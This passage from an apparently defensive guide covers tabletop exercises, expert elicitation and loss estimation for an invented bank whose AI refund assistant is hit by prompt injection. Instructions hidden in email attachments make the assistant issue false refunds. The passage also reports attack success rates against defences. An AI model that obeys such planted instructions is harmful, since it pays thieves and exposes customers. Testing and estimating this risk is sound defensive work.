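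These events call for different specialists. The poisoned filter is a machine learning problem, while the download is close to ordinary malware that happens to come with a model. Players who meet such problems weeks apart have to work out whether they are connected and whether either is an "AI incident" at all, and CISA wanted them to discuss this. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that part of the purpose was to establish a shared vocabulary with companies new to the field. Without one, a police officer who hears from a bank's engineer that someone has poisoned a model may think that someone broke in, and the police may start by looking for a nonexistent intruder.

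The third module introduces government players who have not heard the first two, so the companies have to brief them, as they would when calling the authorities in a real incident. The companies must decide which of two months' events matter, find the evidence and admit what they don't know. If they leave out the filter problem because they think it is resolved, the officials may treat the download as an isolated event. Nobody would have noticed the omission if everyone had followed the story from Day 1.

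The drawback of bringing advisers in late is that they can't correct the early part of the story. A detective might have known on Day 1 that no criminal would behave as the organisers imagined. A small operator can address this by asking one adviser to check the script and another to join late, or by having the late adviser review the early events at the end.

Fitting 64 days into four hours means each hour covers about 16 days, so players might settle in ten minutes something that would take a week of calls between lawyers. An exercise at this pace can show that nobody knows who makes a decision, but it gives little idea of how long the decision would take unless the facilitator asks.

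### The second exercise and the playbook

CISA ran a second exercise in September 2024, about an incident in financial services. The players included AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their own work, which put some of them in much the same position as the example bank. They tried out a draft of a guide to working together during AI incidents. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, CISA says, and the finished guide, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, came out in January 2025. It sets out how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with it. (The legal protection for such sharing comes from the 2015 Act.)

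The playbook is a concrete result, which many exercises never produce. It is harder to tell how much the exercises improved anyone's response. CISA's announcement of the first exercise gives no measurements and consists largely of praise from participants, several of whom sell AI security products.

The bigger limitation for an operator interested in damage is that CISA's published objectives for the exercises don't include estimating it. They concern information sharing, response procedures and gaps in incident plans. The playbook also excludes risks to life, health and property, which include most of what an operator would call damage. These were reasonable choices for a cybersecurity agency that wanted competing companies and officials to talk to each other. The exercises are a good model for consulting outsiders, but not for estimating losses.

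### Adding questions about damage

An operator can keep CISA's format and follow each question about the response with another that needs a number for an answer.

| Question about the response | Question about the damage | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| Who would notice? | How many false refunds would have gone out by then? | Helpline supervisor, refund clerk |
| Who can switch off the system? | How long would it take to reach them, and what would each hour cost? | Head of operations |
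| What would you tell the police? | How much of the money could anyone still recover? | Detective |
| What would you tell customers? | How many would have to wait for money, and what would happen to them? | Debt adviser |
| Whom else would you warn? | How many other firms could the same attack reach before the warning did? | Think-tank analyst |

Players should write down a low and a high figure before anyone speaks, because otherwise most of them will repeat whatever the most senior person says. A note-taker records each answer and the reason for it. The reasons will help the bank turn the answers into an overall loss figure.

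### The example bank's exercise

The bank holds a one-morning exercise. The stated objective is to find out how much a gang could steal in a weekend and who could stop it. The players are the heads of fraud and operations, the helpline supervisor, the refund clerk, the press officer and the bank's lawyer, along with the debt adviser and the analyst. The computer scientist has checked the script, and the detective waits outside. As before, the bank, its figures and everyone's answers are invented.

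The script assumes that the bank has installed the filter and returned its refund limit to $500, because the managers want to know whether they can safely do so. The gang sends five emails an hour from 6 pm on Friday, after the clerk has checked the refund log. One email in five works, so the bank loses $480 an hour. That rate is based on the testers' two refunds in ten tries. By the Wilson method, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%, so the facilitator tells the players that the one-in-five rate is an assumption.

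| Time | News | False refunds so far | What the players say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 pm | The first email arrives | 0 | Nobody would notice |
| Saturday, 10 am | A customer phones about a refund she never asked for | 16 ($7,680) | The helpline would leave a note for Monday |
| Saturday, 8 pm | Another bank circulates a warning about a similar email | 26 ($12,480) | Nobody reads that inbox at weekends |
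| Sunday, 3 pm | Three more customers phone, and one complains online | 45 ($21,600) | The supervisor would call a manager |

At this point, the head of operations says that only the head of fraud can switch off the assistant. The head of fraud had thought that only the head of operations could. The facilitator has someone ring the weekend number in the incident plan, which turns out to be for a desk phone in a locked office. The players agree that it would probably take until 6 pm on Sunday to reach somebody willing to act. By then, the gang would have 48 refunds, worth $23,040. If nobody had acted until the clerk read the log at 2 pm on Monday, the loss would have been $32,640.

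The first phone call mattered most, which work on the filter would not have revealed. If the helpline had raised the alarm on Saturday morning and a manager had switched off the assistant immediately, the bank would have lost $15,360 less than it did by waiting until Sunday evening.

The head of fraud now has five minutes to brief the detective, who asks for the receiving accounts, the times of the payments and the original emails. The bank has the account details and payment times, but its email software deletes attachments after a day, so the hidden instructions from Friday night are gone. Gangs usually empty the first account within two hours, so the bank could at best freeze the last two refunds, which total $960.

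The detective also disputes the script's rate of five emails an hour, because a gang that saw money arriving every hour would send as many as it could before somebody stopped it. At 50 emails an hour, the bank would lose $4,800 an hour and $76,800 by Saturday morning. The head of operations replies that the assistant normally receives about 12 emails an hour, so a surge that large ought to stand out. But nobody at the table watches for one on Friday nights. The note-taker records both rates, because neither the detective nor the bank can say which is more likely.

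The players had treated switching off the assistant as harmless. The debt adviser asks how long it would stay off. The managers guess three days, during which about 170 genuine refund requests would go unanswered and some of those customers would have to borrow money. The bank therefore has to count the harm from its own response as well as from the theft.

### Exercises with police in the room

Operators have few published exercises of this kind to copy. The best example of police, companies and a think tank working through one crime together is about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers or steal its data and demand payment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Exercise Veil Storm After Action Analysis* (2025) describes a tabletop exercise that the think tank ran with Europol, at Europol's headquarters in The Hague, on 14 October 2024, with help from British and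 Canadian police.

The exercise took about five hours. After a briefing on an invented gang called MantiCORE, the players worked through three phases: responding to the attack, preparing to pay, and handling the payment and its aftermath. The organisers introduced seven injects, or new developments in the scenario. Police from North America, Australia and Europe took part alongside prosecutors, financial institutions, cryptocurrency exchanges and firms that help victims recover. The organisers chose people who knew their organisation's procedures and had the authority to speak for it. An operator should probably do the same, because a player who has to check with head office can't say what the organisation would do.

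An invented chat log at the start of the report shows why authority matters. The gang demands $1.5 million within 72 hours from an IT specialist at the victim company, who cannot approve it. He says he must ask the chief executive, then offers $600,000 if the gang will wait a week. Thirteen days after his first message, the gang announces that it will publish some of the company's data.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues for working with police, citing a 2024 IBM finding that ransomware victims who did so had breach costs nearly $1 million lower on average. That gives operators some reason to involve police early, though companies that call the police may also be better prepared in other ways. The figure also doesn't cover thefts as small as the example bank's.

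Most exercises about AI in 2025 and 2026 did not bring AI operators together with police and think tanks. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes the closest to a police exercise, a January 2025 meeting between a research group and public safety agencies in Fairfax County, Virginia. Participants discussed how AI could delay emergency services or damage public trust in them. The attackers in this exercise used AI but did not attack an AI system run by the agencies.

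In May 2026, the UN's computing centre ran a simulated crisis for technology staff from international organisations that combined disruption, misinformation and legal trouble (UNICC, 2026). GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series* advertised a free online exercise for June on the failure of AI that people rely on for daily work, and on the minimum service an organisation must keep up without it. The example bank could also ask what minimum service it must keep up during the three days when its assistant is off.

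G7 finance ministers agreed in October 2026 to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, which may include private financial institutions, according to *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* in The Indian Express. The organisers of these three efforts do not mention police. Some police exercises may be kept private, but for now an operator that wants a detective to take part will have to arrange it.

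*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises held without police in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer had government backing. The officials had no agreed point at which an AI incident became a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks.

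The example bank has both problems on a small scale. Its players argued over whether four phone calls were a coincidence or an attack, and only the supplier could have told them whether other customers' assistants were receiving the same email. The bank could solve the first problem by setting a threshold in advance. For example, if five refunds in one night go to newly entered accounts, the assistant stops paying until a person has checked them. In the script, that would happen at 11 pm on Friday, after a loss of $2,400. The bank would first have to check how often five honest customers change their accounts on the same night.

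### Why tabletop exercises fail

Many exercises go wrong because nobody has decided what they are for. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Billy Hurley of IT Brew that most people who make this mistake hold an exercise because they have heard it is a good idea. They end up playing a game with no measurable result. Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, therefore starts by asking clients why they want one. An objective such as "to practise our response to an AI incident" is too vague for anyone to tell whether it was met. The example bank's objective is to identify an amount of money and a name, so everyone can tell at the end whether the exercise has done so.

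Unbelievable scenarios are another common problem. As Foard puts it, "we're not writing a movie script." A believable scenario can still include bad luck. A consultant who runs exercises for energy companies told Hurley that she might announce that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift, or combine a cyberattack with a storm, because a hostile government would choose such a moment. A gang that waits until Friday evening uses the same reasoning. But if the example bank's script had ended with a run on the bank, the players would probably have stopped taking the questions about the helpline seriously.

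Exercises can also produce a good discussion but no useful record. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* suggests that joint exercises with government should measure how long each decision took, whether the response stopped the attacker, how it affected the service, and whether outside partners received evidence they could use. It also recommends agreeing beforehand on what counts as success, since one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects someone to have investigated it and contained the attack. Kathy Hsu, who wrote the article, is a vice president at AttackIQ, which sells software for testing defences, so she has a commercial interest in more testing. But her measures are sensible, and an operator can record them with a clock and a notebook.

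In a tabletop exercise, though, most of the times are based only on what people say they would do. Managers tend to assume they would answer the phone. Hsu suggests using tabletop exercises to clarify responsibilities and then testing the agreed response in practice. The discussion can also include small practical checks, as when the example bank's facilitator had someone ring the weekend number.

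The last failure comes after the exercise, when everybody agrees that something must change but nobody is assigned to change it. Hsu wants each delay or missing piece of information to lead to a specific correction, with a named person responsible. She adds that completing a correction does not prove that it worked, so the next exercise should check. In the invented example, the bank leaves its exercise with three corrections to make.

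| Problem | Correction | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helpline leaves odd refunds until Monday | Staff call the head of fraud at once | Helpline supervisor | A test call one Saturday |
| Two managers each thought the other could switch off the assistant | Either can do it alone, and both carry a weekend phone | Head of operations | Each switches off the copy from home |
| Attachments disappear after a day | The bank keeps them for 90 days | The engineer | The fraud team asks for a month-old attachment |

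Six weeks later, on a Saturday morning, one of the testers phones the helpline, posing as a customer who has received a refund she never asked for. The head of fraud calls back after 50 minutes. At the script's rate of theft, that delay would have cost the bank $400.

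## Estimating the damage

The example bank knows how often its assistant obeyed the testers and roughly how long its staff would take to react. It doesn't yet know what such thefts would cost in a year. The simplest way to estimate that is to multiply three numbers:

annual loss = attack campaigns a year × successes per campaign × loss per success

A campaign is one group's whole effort against the bank, from the first email to the last. No single adviser can supply all three numbers, and the estimate needs a fourth if the same attack could hit other organisations.

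| Number | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | Police | They hear mostly about reported crimes |
| Successes per campaign | The red team's success rate, times the attempts a gang would make | Gangs may write better or worse emails than the testers |
| Loss per success | The bank's own records | They describe ordinary fraud |
| Other organisations affected | Think tank | Few outsiders know which firms share a supplier |

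The bank should prefer its own records to published figures for the cost of crime. Current estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime vary widely, according to *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* by GovAI, a non-profit research centre on AI governance. Even a reliable total would be little help in estimating the cost of one false refund.

For its first estimate, the bank assumes that a gang would send 5,000 emails over two weeks and that nobody would stop it. At the testers' 3% success rate, the gang would get 150 refunds. Thieves who always asked for $480 would be easy to spot, so the bank assumes an average of $400. One campaign would cost the bank $60,000. The detective expects about two campaigns a year, which would cost $120,000. All the bank's figures are invented. This estimate is for the assistant before the bank added its filter, so that the managers can later work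 out what the filter is worth.

The success rate had a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 5.2%, which means 85 to 260 refunds per campaign, worth $34,000 to $104,000. Managers should ask what else limits the theft before they pay for more testing, which they will probably want when they see a range that wide.

### The limit on cashing out

When the bank asks how a gang would collect 150 refunds, the detective says it probably couldn't. Such a gang usually controls about 20 mule accounts, and the banks that hold them tend to block each one after about three suspicious payments. After about 60 refunds, the gang would have nowhere to send the money and would stop. That reduces the estimated loss to $24,000 a campaign, or $48,000 a year.

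Even at the bottom of the interval, the gang would win 85 refunds but could cash out only 60. The success rate would have to fall below 1.2% to change the damage estimate, so another thousand test emails would not change it if the rate stayed within the interval.

Because the testers repeated each email, the interval should be wider and might reach almost to zero. A gang whose emails all resembled the 37 that failed would steal nothing, but a gang with the attachment email, which worked seven times in ten, would use up its accounts after about 86 attempts. The $24,000 is therefore the loss from a gang that has found a good email. Sending the same 40 emails again would not show how many gangs will find such an email.

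The limit also lowers the detective's estimate from the tabletop exercise. He had suggested that a fast gang could take 160 refunds, worth $76,800, by Saturday morning, but nobody had asked him how many payments the gang could cash out. If it could cash out only 60 refunds of $480, it would have got $28,800. The slower gang in the script had taken only 48 refunds when the managers switched off the assistant, so the limit would not have reduced the bank's loss.

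When an estimate depends so heavily on one fact, that fact needs testing. Suppose thieves find a prepaid card that they can buy online under invented names, one for each refund. The limit disappears, the loss goes back to $60,000 a campaign and $120,000 a year, and the success rate matters again. This could happen without any change at the bank, because it had been relying on other banks, which it doesn't control, to block mule accounts.

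The detective's figure may also be too low because he knows about gangs that the police have investigated, and they may never have caught a gang with a better way of moving money. The bank asks him what would have to change for 60 to be wrong, and what sign of that change it would see first. He suggests watching for refunds to a card company that the bank has rarely paid before. The engineer can set up an alert for that in an hour, and the bank writes the $120,000 beside the $48,000 with a note of when the higher figure would apply.

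### Asking several experts

Doubling either the number of campaigns or the number of refunds doubles the loss, but the number of campaigns is harder to estimate because nobody has a count of past campaigns against refund assistants. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates of AI risk have to rely heavily on experts because there are so few precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly uses experts to estimate the risks of power plants.

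Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking several experts for numbers with ranges and combining their answers. The best-known form is the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a version called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It works like this:

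1. Each expert works alone and gives four answers to every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two ends. They also write down their reasons.
2. The experts meet to discuss the answers, especially where they disagree.
3. Each expert answers again, alone.
4. The organisers combine the second set of answers.

The experts choose their own level of confidence because people asked for a range at a set level, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow. The organisers can then roughly convert the ranges to the same level so that they can be compared. If an expert's best guess is 60 and she is 75% sure that the answer lies between 40 and 100, the organisers multiply the distance from 60 to each end by 90/75, which gives a 90% range of 36 to 108.

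*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the study by Murray and colleagues, puts all the questions about a given attack to the same group of people, because working out one answer often helps with the next.

Full-sized exercises are slow and expensive. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), three rounds typically take three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. An assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. Small and medium-sized organisations cannot afford that, but they can follow the same steps in the same order. The example bank takes an afternoon to ask four people how many gangs will run a campaign against the assistant next year.

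| Person | First answer | Reason | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 1 (0 to 2) | Gangs stick to scams they know | 2 (0 to 3) |
| Computer scientist | 5 (1 to 12) | Somebody will post a working email online | 3 (0 to 7) |
| Think-tank analyst | 2 (0 to 4) | Thieves are only starting to target assistants | 2 (0 to 4) |
| Head of fraud | 1 (0 to 2) | The bank's records show no such theft yet | 1 (0 to 2) |

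In the discussion, the detective accepts that copying an email costs a gang nothing, and the computer scientist learns how hard it is to recruit money mules. Both move their estimates towards the middle. The head of fraud doesn't, although such a theft probably wouldn't show up in the bank's records. The second estimates average 2 and range from 0 to 4.

Averaging the ranges hides that one of the four experts still thinks seven campaigns are possible. Murray and colleagues instead keep each expert's answers together. Their program repeatedly picks an expert at random and calculates a loss using only that person's numbers, so the extreme views stay in the final spread.

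Organisers can give every expert's estimate equal weight, or give more weight to people who have been right before. They can check experts' accuracy by including questions whose answers they already know. A bank, for example, could ask its advisers how many disputed refunds it had last year and see whose ranges contain the true figure. With four advisers and a handful of test questions, the scores would be mostly luck, so the bank is better off with equal weights. Research groups can instead recruit superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments are usually about world politics, though, and someone who is good at predicting elections may know nothing about money mules.

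### Simulation over ranges

The bank now has ranges for two of its inputs. Multiplying all the low ends and then all the high ends would give a very wide range, with no indication of which parts are likely. A Monte Carlo simulation instead picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often each size of loss comes up.

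The computer needs to know how likely each value within a range is. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, a curve that peaks at the best guess. Its average is:

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

The detective thinks a gang could cash out between 30 and 150 refunds, with 60 as his best guess. The formula gives an average of 70. An estimate based only on his best guess would be too low on average, because his range extends much further above 60 than below it.

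A small version of the simulation fits in a table. It uses a low, middle and high value for each input, and gives the middle value four times the weight of each of the others.

| | 30 refunds each | 60 refunds each | 150 refunds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaigns | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Two campaigns | $24,000 | $48,000 | $120,000 |
| Four campaigns | $48,000 | $96,000 | $240,000 |

The average annual loss is $56,000. There is about a 17% chance of losing nothing and a 14% chance of losing at least $120,000. Only the right-hand column depends on the testers' 3%, because in that column the gang can cash out everything it steals.

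These chances assume that the two inputs are independent, which is probably wrong. If gangs find a way to cash out 150 refunds, the attack pays better and more of them will try it. In the extreme case, where four campaigns always go with 150 refunds and no campaigns with 30, the average rises to $72,000 and the chance of losing $240,000 rises from 1 in 36 to 1 in 6, even though none of the individual guesses has changed. A bank that buys simulation software should ask which inputs the software treats as independent.

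### A survey about computer worms

Published estimates of harm from AI-related attacks are recent and mostly concern criminals who use AI rather than attack it. Their dollar figures are of no use to the example bank, but they show how widely careful people's estimates can differ.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy or lock data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017 caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage. Both worms relied on stolen hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. These tools could take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything, and few hackers could write them. Halstead and Righetti consider what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write such a tool within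 three months.

The researchers invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first set of questions in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. Everyone received a 16-page briefing, which left out the researchers' own estimates to avoid influencing the answers. They then estimated the damage in 2026 with and without the new AI ability, assuming that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

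| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, without the new ability | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with it | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without it | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with it | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups thought the AI would make matters much worse, but the experts put the chance of a very costly worm nearly three times as high as the superforecasters did. The questions concerned a hypothetical situation, so the researchers could not score the answers to see which group was closer.

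Halstead and Righetti themselves find the expected damage without the new ability implausibly high. Only two worms had caused at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, and their damage averages roughly $1 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the median expert expected. The gap probably comes from the far end of the range. The median expert gave a 20% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, which adds at most $200 million to the average, and a less than one-in-a-thousand chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which adds between $950 million and $9.5 billion. Most people have no feeling for the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, but that difference would change this estimate by billions of dollars.

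The researchers made a second estimate by considering each class of attacker separately, from lone hackers to leading states. For each class, they multiplied the chance that the attackers could release a worm by the chance that they would want to. They then calculated the chance that no class would attack and subtracted it from 100% to get the chance of at least one attack. If three classes each have a 20% chance of attacking, the chance that none does is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the chance of at least one attack is 49%. Adding the three chances would give 60%, which is too high because it counts a year with two attackers twice.

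They multiplied this by their own damage figures, which ranged from $1 billion to $150 billion. They had reason to be wary of outside figures. One dataset puts the damage from a 2003 worm called SoBig at $65 billion, but it gives no method, and some of its sources may have gained from exaggerating. Using this second method, they estimated that the AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first big worm. Within each group, the top of the 90% range was still ten to a hundred times the bottom.

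The groups mostly agreed on the total damage but disagreed about who would cause it. An operator that asks its advisers only for a total would miss such a disagreement, which matters because a safeguard that stops amateurs may do little against a government. However, a commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than building an estimate from parts. The worm study gives some reason to doubt this, since its direct estimates of total damage fitted history worst. An operator with a few spare hours could use both methods and look into any large gap between the results.

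The survey had no discussion round, so the respondents never heard each other's reasons. Halstead and Righetti suggest using the Delphi method next time. The sample was also small, and some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report. The survey's forecasts are perhaps the best warning about expert judgement. The median expert expected AI to acquire the new ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Within months, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become so much better at writing hacking tools that Halstead and Righetti called both forecasts conservative.

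### What discussion can and cannot fix

Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would help criminals who lock small companies' computers and demand a ransom. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, then join a discussion in an online workshop run by superforecasters and answer again.

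They still disagreed, much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess at the number of attackers has no upper limit. For the example bank, the 3% that the testers measured is therefore probably less uncertain than the number of gangs or the number of refunds they can cash out.

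The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as perhaps they should if they know their colleagues disagree. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some took account of the disagreement and others hardly did. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value for a world without AI and gave a figure three times lower. A facilitator who reads the answers before the meeting can catch mistakes like that.

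The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts and answer the same questions as the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. Neither set is necessarily right, but the difference matters to an operator considering a chatbot in place of a detective, because the two sets differed most on quantities, which are what it needs the detective to estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions yet, and offer them mainly so that other experts can say where they disagree.

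### Twenty banks with one supplier

The example bank's estimate covers only its own losses, but the analyst has found that twenty banks use the same supplier's model to answer emails. If separate gangs copy the method and each attacks a different bank, every gang has its own mule accounts, and one wave costs 20 × $24,000, or $480,000. If a single gang attacks all twenty, it can still cash out only 60 refunds, and the total stays at $24,000. The analyst relies on the police to judge how quickly a trick spreads from one gang to another.

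Copying can make the worst month worse without changing the average loss. With two campaigns a year at every bank, the twenty banks lose a total of $960,000 a year, whether the attacks come together or months apart. If each bank has a one-in-six chance of an attack in any month and the attacks are independent, the chance of all twenty being attacked in the same month is (1/6)^20, which is effectively zero. If the attacks all come in waves, it happens about twice a year. A simulation of the whole sector should therefore use a single draw for all the banks to decide whether a working email is in circulation, rather than a separate draw for each bank.

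A wave of attacks could also weaken the limit on cashing out. Banks block mule accounts after about three payments when their fraud teams have time. If the same teams are busy with thefts from their own assistants, each account may last for five or ten payments, and the estimate of $24,000 a bank could be too low.

Comiter's Belfer Center report proposes a way to prepare for this, which he calls rapid shared vulnerability mapping. Policymakers would require operators to record which assets their AI systems have in common, such as training data, models and tools. If an attacker compromised one of those assets, the operator would know immediately which other systems were in danger, without having to investigate first. Comiter wanted these maps to form part of the plans for responding to an attack. The example bank's map might begin like this:

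| Shared asset | Where else the bank uses it | Who else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's language model | A tool that summarises complaints | About twenty banks |
| The program that opens attachments | The inbox for loan applications | Unknown |
| The customer look-up | The telephone service | Nobody |

When the testers found that instructions in an attachment could produce refunds, someone with this map would have checked the loan inbox the same day. The map takes little work to make. The main difficulty is keeping it up to date, since people using a map that leaves out last month's new tool may think they are safer than they are.

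The right-hand column is harder to fill in. In Comiter's example, administrators look up which of their systems used the same dataset. An organisation can do that alone, but a bank can't look up what other banks use. The supplier has a list of its customers but may not want competitors to see it, and thieves would find it useful too. A regulator or an industry's information-sharing centre could keep the list confidential and warn everyone on it. Until one of them holds such a list, the analyst's figure of twenty is a guess from press releases and job advertisements.

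### Losses that resist a price

The formula counts stolen refunds. Some other losses, such as the hours staff spend on disputes, are fairly easy to add. Others have no obvious price, and they are the only reason some operators worry about an attack.

The bank can at least approximate the damage from lost trust. If one customer in a thousand leaves after reading about the theft, the bank loses 300 customers. If each brings in $150 a year, that is $45,000 a year, nearly as much as the thieves would take. The one-in-a-thousand rate is a guess, which the bank could improve by checking how many customers left after earlier bad news.

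Harm to other people is easier to leave out, because the bank doesn't pay for it. About 170 customers would wait for refunds while the assistant was off, and the debt adviser thinks one in ten of them would have to borrow to get through the week. Reporting that 17 people would go into debt is more accurate than putting a price on their interest and worry, and it is harder to ignore. People whose names the thieves used may also have their own accounts frozen during an investigation.

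The published studies also leave out a great deal. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can cause psychological and physical harm, and even deaths, but count only economic harm so that they can compare everything in dollars. Halstead and Righetti exclude the political consequences of NotPetya, which was part of a long Russian campaign against Ukraine, because economic losses are easier to analyse. These omissions are reasonable in a research paper, provided that nobody later quotes the dollar figures as the total harm.

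An operator whose system can injure people has to decide whether to put a dollar value on injuries. Comiter suggests looking at the cost analysis of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which does this for deaths and injuries when it evaluates new rules for cars. That makes sense for millions of drivers who each face a small risk, because the agency has crash records and needs some way to compare rules. It works less well for a rare attack that nobody has seen yet.

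Suppose a stranger persuades the bank's assistant to reveal the new address of a customer who moved to escape a violent partner. If the managers put the chance of a resulting death at one in 100,000 a year, and price a death at $10 million, the expected loss is $100, which looks negligible beside $48,000 in stolen refunds. But nobody at the bank has any basis for the one in 100,000, and money could not make up for the death to the customer's family.

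A written description of the worst case is more useful here. In a page or less, the bank describes what the attacker does, who gets hurt, which safeguards have to fail, and whether anyone would notice in time or could undo the harm. The advisers can check each step, as they would with the analyst's warning about a run on the bank. For example, the detective may know whether violent partners have tried to get addresses from helplines, and the testers can find out whether the assistant would reveal one.

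The same treatment suits a loss on which the experts' estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred after discussion, or an average that depends mostly on one tiny probability, as the worm estimates did. Halstead and Righetti would be reluctant to give up numbers altogether. They accept that a precise figure can give people too much confidence, but point out that judgements in words are also biased and make disagreements harder to see. Two managers can both call an attack "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other 30%.

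The example bank therefore gives a dollar estimate only where its advisers can defend one. It records the theft as $48,000 a year, along with the range from the simulation and the $120,000 that would apply if thieves found a better way to cash out. It describes the address leak on a separate page, with no dollar figure, and puts that page first so that the managers read it before the theft estimates.

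## Judging whether the exercise was any good

The example bank's report goes next to its board. One board member, who took no part in the exercise and has never tested software, has to advise the others on whether to trust it. An auditor or a regulator would start in much the same position. She can't repeat the attacks, but she can find out what the testers did and whether their evidence supports their conclusions. She and her findings are invented, like the bank.

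### What the testers left out

She begins by comparing the scope statement with the testers' records. One of the three attackers in the scope statement is a malicious employee, but all 40 test emails could have come from a stranger. The testers ran out of time and never used the refund log or the assistant's written instructions, as the employee would. They listed poisoning and bribery as untested but forgot to list the malicious employee, so a reader would assume they had played that role and failed.

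She also asks who chose the attackers. People who built a system may unintentionally leave out attacks they have no defence against. The bank's managers drew up the list and two outsiders criticised it, which is reassuring. Testers can also narrow an exercise after it starts. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

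A high success rate can likewise come from one trick used repeatedly. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *AutoPI* that testers should also report how many different techniques worked. They cite an earlier test of two automated attackers. One kept refining attacks that already worked, and it succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct weaknesses. The other kept trying new approaches, and it succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81.

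Even a persistent attacker may not use a technique as effectively as possible. In tests of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash that Damianakis and Psounis also cite, the model resisted a general automated attacker in 60% of scenarios, despite 150 attempts at each. When the attacker had to use one technique, faking a new turn in the conversation, the model resisted it in only 36%.

The board member therefore asks the bank's testers to sort their 40 emails by technique. They count nine techniques, but 26 of the emails use only three of them, and two techniques have one email each. If a technique was tried in only one email and failed, the testers may have written that email badly.

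### How hard they tried

Success rates mean little unless the testers also report how many attempts they made. In the Gray Swan contest, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes a different test of the same model, in which Gray Swan's automated attacker targeted coding agents. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. All four figures could be correct, but a board shown only the 0.5% would think much better of the model than one shown only the 63.0%.

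A count of attempts can also mislead if AI wrote the attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a study in which AI models attacked AI agents, notes that AI attackers sometimes refuse to write an attack. An operator that uses AI attackers should check how often they refused and have people write the missing attacks.

The bank's testers spent 25 person-days on attacks, which compares well with the gang's two weeks. But they spent most of that time before the bank added its filter. They chose 40 emails for the original assistant and wrote only ten for the filtered one, so the board should have less confidence in the results for the assistant that customers will use.

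### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers often test defences with a published list of fixed attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence does. This needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but a defence can do well just by recognising the wording on the list. An adaptive attacker sees what fails and tries something else.

To measure the difference, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on AI agents doing jobs such as banking and booking travel. Their fixed attack used a standard wording. For the adaptive attack, an AI model looked at how often earlier versions had worked, suggested why the others had failed and wrote a new one. It had six rounds for each goal, and nobody told it which defence it was facing. These are the results for four of the defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

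| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts what the agent may do | 2.6% | 6.4% |

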